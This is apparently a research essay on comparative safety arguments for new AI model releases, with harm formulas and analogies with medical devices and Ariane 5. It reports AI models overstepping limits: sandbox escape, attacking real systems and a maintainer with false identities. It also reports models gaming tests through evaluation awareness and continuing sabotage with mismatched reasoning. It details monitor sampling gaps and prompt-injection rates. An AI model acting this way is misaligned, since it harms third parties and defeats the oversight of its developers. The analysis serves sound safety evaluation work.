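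Some of the scores already let gains offset losses. The rate for single harmful requests combines 16 policy areas, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 gave both more correct and more incorrect answers than Mythos 5, and its net score was about the same. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements would consider Mythos 5.1 worse.

The severity of the failures matters too, and the increase in failures may overstate the increase in harm. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on single harmful requests came from requests about illegal drugs. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the answers it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included practical details. Its reviewers also found that in long conversations in several areas, the model went further than it should have but still declined the most dangerous steps.

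With the website's system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled single harmful requests as well as Fable 5 and still refused fewer innocent ones. This suggests that much of the higher failure rate on the API could have been avoided while keeping refusals of innocent requests below Fable 5's level. For biological weapons, the prompt closed most but not all of the gap.

Anthropic's production safeguards also helped limit the losses. But keeping the same safeguards does not prevent a regression if the model behind them responds inappropriately more often. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. If those safeguards missed 1% of inappropriate conversations with either model, the number getting through on the API would rise from 6 to 27 per 10,000 attempts. To show non-regression, the developer has to test the model and its safeguards together on that hazard.

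### Rules in between

One compromise is to forbid offsetting for catastrophic hazards and allow it for the rest. It resembles the French rule on collective accidents and the EU Code's risk-by-risk comparison. Under this compromise, Anthropic could have used better resistance to prompt injection to offset the loss on surveillance, but not the loss on biological weapons. Offsetting the surveillance loss is hard to defend to the people under surveillance.

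Another option is to allow offsetting only within a class of similar hazards. This works best when the harms are of the same kind and fall on the same people, as with two types of online shopping fraud. Broader classes can group harms that differ in kind or in whom they affect. For example, Fable 5.1's results on false claims about finished work and on falsehoods requested by a system prompt both concern honesty, but the first kind of falsehood misleads the person who gave the model the work, while the second may mislead a company's customers. If the class is "misuse", a developer could offset an increase in help with weapons by reducing advice about drugs.

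A developer could also limit how much each hazard may grow. If no hazard may grow by more than half, the harm from stalking in the example could rise from 2 to 3 but not to 5. The rise in surveillance failures on the API, from 4% to 27%, would exceed any sensible limit. Percentage limits work badly for very rare failures, where a rise from one case to two is a doubling, so those failures need absolute limits. The developer could set these by dividing an overall safety target among the hazards, much as STRMTG has companies divide theirs among the dangerous situations an automated vehicle can get into.

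The first and third of these ideas work well together. For catastrophic hazards, the developer would have to show that the risk has not risen by more than a negligible margin. For other hazards, it could accept a loss if total risk falls, the loss stays within a limit set before testing, and the risk from that hazard remains acceptable on its own. It should also explain why it can't repair the loss without giving up the gain, and who will bear the harm in the meantime.

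Such a rule can be strict because failing it need not block the release. Under the EU Code, a model that isn't "similarly safe or safer" for some risk loses only the lighter duties that come with that status. A developer can likewise drop the comparison for the hazard that got worse and assess that hazard in absolute terms. Anthropic's reviewers judged Fable 5.1 comparable to Mythos 5 across most policy areas. For surveillance, Anthropic would instead need to estimate how much a stalker could do with the model through the API, and how often its monitoring would stop them.

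## Why equal safety scores do not make a more capable model equally safe

A new model can misbehave as often as its predecessor on every test and still cause more harm. Most safety scores measure only how often a model fails. As models become more capable, people tend to use them more, and their failures tend to get past safeguards more often and do more damage.

### A simple model of expected harm

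For a given hazard, expected harm is roughly the product of four numbers:

$$H = u \times a \times s \times d$$

Here $u$ is the number of uses, $a$ is the share of uses in which the model attempts something harmful, $s$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds despite the safeguards, and $d$ is the average damage from a successful attempt. Agreeing to a user's harmful request counts as an attempt.

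Suppose a company replaces an AI agent with a more capable one:

| | Baseline | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 10 million | 30 million |
| Rate of harmful attempts | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 20% |
| Successful attempts per year | 100 | 600 |
| Damage per success | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $6 million |

A test that counts harmful attempts gives both models the same score, but the new model causes six times as much harm. A test that counted successes with the safeguards running would show that the rate had doubled, from 0.001% to 0.002%, but would not measure the growth in use.

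To find how far the attempt rate must fall to keep expected harm constant, set the two products equal and solve for the new rate:

$$a_N = a_B \times \frac{u_B}{u_N} \times \frac{s_B}{s_N} \times \frac{d_B}{d_N} = 0.01\% \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 1 \approx 0.0017\%$$

The rate of attempts would have to fall by 83%, to one in 60,000 uses. If the damage per successful attempt also doubled, the rate would have to fall to one in 120,000. Showing that a rate is below one in 60,000 takes about 180,000 trials with no attempts.

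The formula is crude because it multiplies averages. If a model attempts harm most often in the situations where the damage would be greatest, the true figure is higher.

### Better scores and a higher risk rating

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to selected organisations in April 2026, had better safety scores than earlier models but probably posed more risk. According to Anthropic's system card, it cooperated with misuse less than half as often as Claude Opus 4.6 in adversarial tests, and deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. In a simulated workplace designed to tempt models into destructive shortcuts, it took them 0.3% of the time, significantly less often than all previous models. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk.

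Anthropic explains this by comparing models to mountain guides. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more dangerous places.

A more capable model can do more damage in a single failure. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview could use four bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. In another test, a simulated user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a closed-off computer and contact the researcher in charge. It did, and then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. A weaker model with the same inclinations would probably have failed to break out.

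People also give a capable model more freedom. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely, often with more access and less supervision than earlier models had. Good safety scores can encourage this. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 80% of an agent's harmful code changes, and the company drops the review after a few months without trouble. The share of harmful changes that get through rises from 20% to 100%, so the harm stays constant only if the agent attempts them a fifth as often.

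In its alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic argues that staff check the model's work because it makes mistakes, and that these checks would also limit the damage if the model deliberately did poor safety research. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable.

A more capable model can also cause harms that the old hazard list left out. Before staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent inside the company, Anthropic spent 24 hours running about a dozen checks on it. The checks missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in later, monitored use. This behaviour occurred in long sessions on a computer with network access, which Anthropic had struggled to imitate in its automated tests.

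If the baseline could not cause a certain harm, its expected harm of that kind was zero. The new model's permitted attempt rate is then also zero, which no realistic improvement in behaviour can achieve. The developer has to assess the new harm in absolute terms.

Even a company's general policy can omit an important hazard. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that version 3 of Anthropic's policy did not treat cyberattacks as a major category, although Mythos Preview's hacking ability was the main reason Anthropic withheld it from the public. Anthropic confirms that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. Limiting access was still sensible, because it reduces the number of uses and lets the developer choose the users.

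### How Anthropic assessed the risk

Anthropic's risk update uses the middle part of the formula, in which a model has to attempt a harmful action and the attempt has to succeed. It assesses these two conditions separately, then applies the results to six pathways to serious harm. These include undermining safety research, planting weaknesses in code that later models could exploit, and copying the model's weights to an outside server. The update considers only use within Anthropic because the model was not generally available.

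Anthropic assessed the pathways without numbers, rating each reason for reassurance as weak or moderate and none as strong. It could not rely much on Mythos Preview being incapable, because the model might manage every task the pathways require if it had enough computing power, no monitoring and repeated tries. The case rested mainly on the model probably not being inclined to try, and on its limited ability to act unnoticed.

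The evidence about Mythos Preview's covert ability was mixed. On one test of hidden side tasks, the model's rate of undetected success in runs with long written reasoning was 3.8%, up from about zero for earlier models. On some other tests of covert ability, it did worse than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also argued that similar training would probably produce another model without dangerous goals of its own, because earlier models had shown no signs of pursuing such goals and were not good enough at concealment to have hidden them reliably. It gave this argument from continuity less weight than before, because the gap in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases. That seems right, since a clean record is weaker evidence of safety when a model might be able to hide its misconduct.

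Not every alignment result had improved. External testers gave models partly completed AI research tasks that already contained small acts of sabotage. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output did not match its written reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. If the 65% applies to the early version, that version continued the sabotage in this apparently covert way in about 8% of all cases, compared with 0.15% for Opus 4.6. The setup is artificial, since in ordinary use a model would have to begin the sabotage itself. But a per-hazard comparison would have flagged this result regardless of the average.

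Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low but higher than before, and that keeping it low requires safeguards to improve faster as models become more capable. Unchanged safeguards are therefore not a good reason for reassurance in a comparative argument about a more capable model.

### When a model recognises the test

So far we have assumed that the measured rate is the true rate. But many models can recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and some then behave differently. Comparing two models cancels out the resulting error only if the error is the same for both.

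Let $e$ be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, $r$ its failure rate when it does not, and $q$ its failure rate when it does. The measured rate is

$$m = (1-e)\,r + e\,q$$

Suppose neither model fails when it recognises a test, so $q = 0$. When the baseline doesn't recognise a test, or is in real use, it fails 1.0% of the time. It recognises 10% of tests, so its measured failure rate is 0.9%. The new model fails 1.6% of the time under the same conditions but recognises half of the tests, so its measured failure rate is 0.8%. It looks slightly safer in testing, although it fails 60% more often in real use.

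Successive models differ in how often awareness of a test influences their choices. Anthropic looked for this influence using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it appeared in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct a comparison of the models' safety scores for this effect.

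A small experiment, done over a couple of days, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two models in an artificial environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Cheating rate | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
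|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated 40% less often than its predecessor when the sentence was absent and 87% less often when it was present. The size of the improvement therefore depended heavily on how obvious the test was. This result is tentative and comes from a single environment.

Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The sentence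 in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect.

Experiments that alter a model's internal activity also give mixed results. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) strengthened or weakened the activity associated with test awareness. Strengthening it made models carry out more tasks, both hypothetical and real. Weakening it had varied effects, but compliance rose, especially in Qwen3. This suggests that test awareness had been suppressing harmful actions in the unmodified model, and that a safety audit would therefore have understated its worst behaviour.

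An ordinary update can change a model's evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It compared successive training stages of the Olmo models and found that awareness was already present after the initial training and grew during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months. A baseline only a few months old may therefore be much less aware than its successor.

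How often a model says it might be in a test is a poor measure of how well it can recognize one. The external testers of Mythos Preview asked models to tell real deployment data from imitations made with test software. Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time, and Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time. But in tests where nobody raised the subject, Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test 12% of the time, and Opus 4.6 never did. Comparing only these mentions would have made the two models' ability to recognize tests look very different.

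When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal states, it found signs in about 29% of test conversations that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. In real internal use, such signs appeared in only 7 of about 2,700 turns. Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, so it had no earlier figure to compare with the 29%.

Anthropic did, however, suppress the internal activity linked to awareness of being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeat its automated behaviour tests. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with misuse, but stayed below the levels of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without suppression. This comparison probably put the new model at a disadvantage, since suppressing awareness in earlier models had caused similar increases. The result is fairly good evidence that awareness alone did not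 produce the better scores. Still, Anthropic could suppress the activity only mildly before the model's output began to degrade, and it did not use suppression in its most realistic tests.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on monitored internal use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. But such use rarely includes the strange or hostile situations that tests can create.

Two models' scores can also be nearly equal because a test has become too easy to expose either model's weaknesses. This happened with Anthropic's automated test of attacks through web pages, on which both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had near-perfect scores. Anthropic then hired professional attackers, who succeeded at least once against Opus 4.6 in 80% of 148 new test environments. The same attacks worked against Sonnet 4.6 in 55% of them.

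An evaluation can't be used to rank models that all score zero, either. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by any of four frontier models working as coding assistants.

Capability scores can be misleading too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers. A successor that did this more often would appear to be better at searching.

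### When capability makes a model safer

Capability can also reduce risk. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files, and is harder to fool. Resistance to prompt injection has improved a lot. The table gives the success rates of prompt injection attacks on models that were operating a computer, with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards.

| Attacker | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reduction |
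|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 17.8% | 0.43% | 41-fold |
| Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | 21.4% | 3.7-fold |

Suppose that use triples and each successful attack does twice the damage, while the number of attacks per use stays the same. Expected harm from attackers who try once would still fall by about 85%. Expected harm from persistent attackers would rise by about 64%, because their success rate fell only 3.7-fold while the combined effect of more use and greater damage is a sixfold increase. The gains were also uneven. In coding tasks without extended reasoning, persistent attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview 2.5% of the time and never against Opus 4.6.

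More capable models may also be better at judging requests. Mowshowitz discusses an argument by the commentator Janus that a sufficiently intelligent model can tell which users intend harm. He accepts this in part, but points out that an attacker can split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests, or deceive an innocent person into asking. In tests, Mythos Preview cooperated less with misuse without refusing more innocent requests, which supports the weaker claim that greater capability helps a model recognize misuse.

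Some critics doubt that good scores reveal good values at all. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who compares Mythos Preview to a brilliant candidate in imperial China's civil service examinations. The candidate would write excellent essays on Confucian ethics because he is able to predict what the examiner wants. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that Anthropic trained away the visible warning signs without understanding their cause.

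Anthropic can partly answer this objection because it designed the new training exercises to differ from its alignment tests and did not adjust the exercises based on the test results. The model is therefore less likely to have learned only to pass those tests, though a capable model might work out what testers want without being trained to pass them. The objection is weaker for prompt injection, because resisting an attack is itself the skill users need.

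Greater capability is most likely to reduce overall risk when the harm comes from mistakes or from outsiders fooling the model, and the new model gets no more access than the old one. For example, a better assistant working in the same spreadsheets with the same permissions should corrupt fewer of them. When the harm takes skill, as with hacking, weapons development or evading a monitor, greater capability raises both the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Overall risk then falls only if the attempt rate drops enough to more than offset both increases combined.

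### Adjusting the comparison for capability

A capability-adjusted comparison would ask whether expected harm has risen, instead of whether the failure rate has. For each hazard, the new model passes if

$$\frac{a_N}{a_B} \le \frac{u_B\, s_B\, d_B}{u_N\, s_N\, d_N}$$

The developer needs evidence for every term. It has to forecast use, including use by new kinds of customers, and revisit the comparison if actual use exceeds the forecast. To estimate the chance of success, it has to attack each model with its safeguards in place and make a serious effort to elicit its capabilities. The damage estimate has to reflect the access people will actually give the new model, which may be much broader than in the tests.

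To compare attempt rates, the developer could replay the same real tasks with both models, measure evaluation awareness in both by the same method, and repeat the tests with that awareness suppressed. One awareness score may not be enough to correct for it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that the term covers more than one ability, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that what models represent internally can differ from what they state.

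The uncertainties multiply as well. In the example at the start, the permitted rate was one attempt in 60,000 uses. If the estimated changes in use, success and damage could each be too low by a factor of two, expected harm might be eight times higher than the best estimate. To allow for that, the rate would have to be below one in 480,000. Showing this would take about 1.4 million trials without an attempt.

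Reducing the other terms will often be easier. The developer could give the new model only the old one's permissions at first, keep human review in place, or limit the number of users until it has evidence from real use. These measures also simplify the comparison, because fewer terms have changed.

A stricter rule would allow comparative arguments only for models that are no more capable than the baseline in any relevant respect. With the same access and safeguards, such a model should not succeed at harmful actions more often, do more damage or create new hazards. It is also less likely to detect tests that worked on the baseline. This rule would remove most of the problem, though the developer would still have to check the model's propensities and awareness of tests, and a low price could still increase use. The EU Code's requirement that benchmark scores not rise is close to such a rule.

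Like the EU condition, the rule would exclude most flagship models, including Mythos Preview, and mainly admit smaller and cheaper ones. A developer releasing a model that advances the frontier would need either the adjusted comparison or a full reassessment. If the baseline could not cause the harm, only the full reassessment would be enough.

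## When the baseline itself was never shown to be safe

Even a comparison that accounts for differences in capability, use and awareness of being tested shows only that the new model is no riskier than the baseline. It can't establish that the baseline is safe if nobody already has good grounds for thinking so.

### How much confidence a successor inherits

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the baseline is acceptably safe and 98% confident that the new model is no riskier in the context where people will use it. The chances of error are 5% and 2%. In the worst case the two errors never coincide, so at least one premise is false with a probability of 7%:

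$$P(\text{both hold}) \ge 0.95 + 0.98 - 1 = 0.93$$

If the errors are independent, the figure is 93.1%, which is almost the same. If they overlap as much as possible, it is 95%, and the comparison can never raise it above that. If a premise is false, the new model might still be safe, but the argument gives no reason to think so. Littlewood and colleagues' formula for a replaced system contains the same subtraction.

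| Confidence in the baseline | Confidence in the comparison | Guaranteed confidence in both |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 60% | 98% | 58% |

Better evidence that raises confidence in the baseline's safety from 95% to 99% adds four percentage points to confidence in the new model's safety, while cutting the chance of error in the comparison from 2% to 0.1% adds less than two. Developers who release frequent updates still have a reason to work on the comparison instead, because each release needs a new one, while the assessment of the baseline looks finished.

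Confidence can also fall after the release. If new evidence cuts confidence in the baseline from 95% to 60%, the guarantee for its successor falls from 93% to 58%, although nobody has changed the successor or found anything wrong with it. Confidence also falls in any later model whose safety case relies on the successor.

### When both models pass a test that misses the fault

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's training method produces a serious fault, and that two successive models either both have it or both lack it. The developer's test catches the fault 90% of the time, and both models pass.

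If the test's misses were independent, the chance that both models have the fault would be

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1^2}{0.2 \times 0.1^2 + 0.8} \approx 0.25\%$$

But perhaps the test fails for a reason that applies to both models, such as having no scenario in which the fault appears. There is then a 10% chance that it misses the fault in both and a 90% chance that it catches it in both:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%$$

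This is the same as the probability after the first model passed, so the second pass gave no new evidence. A developer who treated the two results as independent would underestimate the danger tenfold.

Engineers call this a common-cause error. It is hard to notice in a comparison because both models have the fault to the same degree, so the finding that the new one is no worse may be correct. More prompts of the same kind won't reveal it, but a different kind of test or an outside tester might.

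### Hip implants and the devices before them

US law has allowed comparative arguments for medical devices since 1976. A manufacturer can sell most moderate-risk devices once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or evidence that it is as safe and effective despite the differences. Congress let devices already on sale in 1976 serve as predicates although the FDA had never assessed most of them, much as the EU Code admits AI models from before July 2025. A newly cleared device can be the predicate for the next.

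In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL artificial hip without a clinical trial. The hip, made by Johnson & Johnson's DePuy, had a metal ball that moved in a metal cup, and wear released cobalt and chromium into the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled it in August 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the regulatory history of the ASR XL hip implant in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). The claims of equivalence went back through 95 devices and more than five decades, to metal hips that surgeons had largely stopped using. Even if every comparison had been sound, the chain would have provided no evidence that the ASR XL was safe, because there was no such evidence for the earliest devices. The ASR XL's own comparison was also weak, because its cup was unusually shallow,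 which increased wear at the edge.

Gaps like this are common. Zuckerman, Brown and Das (2014) looked for public scientific evidence behind 50 implants that the FDA had cleared by this route. They found some for 8 of the implants and for 31 of the 1,105 predicates listed for them. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that devices were about six times as likely to have the most serious class of recall if a predicate had had one. Some of that difference may reflect the type of product, since a heart pump is riskier than a thermometer regardless of its predicates.

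A manufacturer's voluntary recall of a predicate doesn't normally cancel the clearance of devices that relied on it. The EU Code at least gives a developer six months to find another reference model or do the missing work.

In 2011, an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that equivalence to existing devices could not serve as an evaluation of safety and effectiveness before sale. The committee did not claim that many devices on the market were unsafe. The method probably works well enough for simple products with a long and visible record. In 2016, the FDA abandoned it for metal-on-metal hips and required manufacturers to show safety and effectiveness directly, which amounts to a full reassessment.

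### Ariane 5

The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from its baseline, Ariane 4, where the software had worked well for years. On Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, a value related to horizontal speed exceeded 32,767, the most its storage format could hold, and the guidance units shut down. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course and broke up.

The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that engineers had deliberately left this conversion unprotected because the value could not get that large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast, and nobody had checked the old assumption against the new flight path. The calculation had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers kept it, partly because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

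The rocket carried a backup guidance unit with identical hardware and software. It had failed a fraction of a second before the main one, for the same reason. A second unit protects against a broken component, but not against an error that both units share.

A simulation with the real guidance unit and Ariane 5's own trajectory could have revealed the fault, but the engineers used a substitute for the unit in their system tests, partly because they considered the real one already qualified. Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence about Ariane 4, but not about how the software would handle a value it had never received.

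### How "very low" became "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic reached much the same rating for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, partly because earlier models with similar training had shown no sign of dangerous goals in wide use. It later applied this argument from continuity to Mythos Preview.

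Anthropic wrote that it could not rely on this argument for all its future models. The argument depended on experience with a similarly trained model that was not dramatically less capable, and on the absence of warning signs despite good visibility into that model's use.

The February report also rated the risk from automated research "very low". An outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the section did not adequately support this rating. The rating concerned a different threat, but later models' assessments would build on it.

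From April to July, Anthropic's assessments of new models carried forward the alignment risk rating of "very low", though some noted a rise in risk. Its update for Mythos Preview also disclosed errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant risks at that level of capability, but warned that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

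Then came a series of disclosures about cybersecurity tests. The dates matter because some of the incidents happened well before anyone knew about them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into real third-party systems during a test |
| February | Anthropic rates the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents takes place |
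| 24 July | Anthropic releases Opus 5, finding no increase in alignment risk |
| 25 to 28 July | Mythos 5 acts against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the three incidents |
| 4 August | The Institute discloses its own |
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report raises the rating from "very low" to "low" |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also rated "low" |
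| 9 September | Anthropic publishes a fuller analysis and discloses the January incident |
| 23 October | Anthropic and the Institute publish separate analyses of the July test |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked the models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

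Anthropic's own incidents had a different cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it to them. In one case, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. The affected organisations could not be relied on to raise the alarm, since two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

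### What Anthropic revised

The August report changed Anthropic's overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings. It covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model, but not Opus 5.

A later report changed Fable 5's risk rating from "very low" to "low". Nobody had refuted the finding that Opus 5 was no riskier than Fable 5, but it now meant only that Opus 5 was no riskier than a model rated "low". Readers of the Opus 5 card wouldn't notice the difference unless they knew about the later report.

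Anthropic attributed the change to the incident disclosures but said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's test when it published the new rating, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Raising the rating still seems right, because an argument deserves less trust once people learn that the tests behind it missed something serious, even if they can't yet say which step is wrong.

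Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The audits had this gap for every model, so comparing models' results could not reveal it.

Monitoring also had a gap. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its work on monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The security commentary reports that monitors read only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which the incidents behind the new rating occurred. If the monitors had sampled whole runs at that rate, they would have had about a 1% chance of reading at least one of the six runs behind the July disclosures.

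This weakens the February argument, which relied on good visibility into how earlier models behaved. Anthropic published that argument after the January break-in had happened. The incident does not refute the argument's main claim, since Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task. But in February Anthropic also judged that overeager pursuit of a user's task was unlikely to contribute to its most serious risks. It now says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of such known faults can be. Comparing each model with its predecessor would have preserved the earlier judgement, because all the models had this fault to some degree.

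AISI made a mistake much like that of the Ariane engineers. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew.

None of this shows that Anthropic's products are unsafe in ordinary use. All the incidents happened during hacking exercises with normal safeguards removed, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three it studied in depth. "Low" may well be correct, but the earlier "very low" was supported by less evidence than its repetition across a series of documents suggested.

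### What the later analyses added

Anthropic first said that Claude appeared to have believed its real targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation after concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless about possible harm. A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. A safeguard that depends on the model's own account of events can therefore repeat the model's error.

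The October analyses examined AISI's July test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) described experiments in which AISI replayed the worst run in a simulation, after adding as many as 16 indications to the model's notes on its earlier work that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

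They also tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempts | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
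| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score mainly because it ran into obstacles. Like Ariane 4's unprotected number, it was safe within limits that a stronger successor might exceed. Järviniemi and colleagues think such obstacles may partly explain why the rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to the two later OpenAI models. Astra's result is hard to interpret because Astra usually stated that its tools' output was fabricated. A developer who uses an old model's clean record as a baseline should therefore find out why the record is clean.

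The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. In Anthropic's September replication of a different incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The drop appears far larger in AISI's scenarios.

The cause of the improvement is uncertain too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether it came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic had some evidence for training, because it found in September that adding alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of AISI's runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Claude models suspected a test much more often.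 AISI therefore could not confidently credit the improvement to alignment, though both explanations may be partly true.

An outside test before release might have helped settle the question, but Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI had exposed the most serious problem with the predecessor that served as the baseline.

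### If the new model only replaces the old one

A developer can accept all this and still defend the release. If the new model replaces the old one and is no riskier, withholding it would leave people with a model that is at least as dangerous. The decision to release can therefore be right even if the new model isn't safe in absolute terms.

This is a good reply, and it fits Mythos 5.1 well. If the improvement over Mythos 5 is real, it would be perverse to keep using Mythos 5 until someone proved its successor safe. But if Mythos 5.1 is only better at recognizing tests, the developer has replaced Mythos 5 with a model whose fault no longer shows up in testing and is harder to repair.

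The reply also holds only if the baseline is the product that the new one replaces. The old metal hips at the start of the ASR XL's ancestry had long been out of general use. A patient who didn't get an ASR XL would probably have received a hip with a plastic lining, so equivalence to the old metal hips didn't show whether patients were better off with the ASR XL.

The old model often stays available after an update. If the same people make the same requests and divide them between two equally risky models, the total harm doesn't change. But an attacker with access to both can choose whichever model fails on a given prompt. In the earlier example of 9,300 shared prompts, each model failed on 93, and 65 of these were the same, so the attacker can succeed on 121 prompts, 30% more than with either model alone. A developer who argues that the new model replaces the old one's risk therefore has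 to retire the old model or count the risk of both together. Developers can't retire a downloadable model, because other people still have copies.

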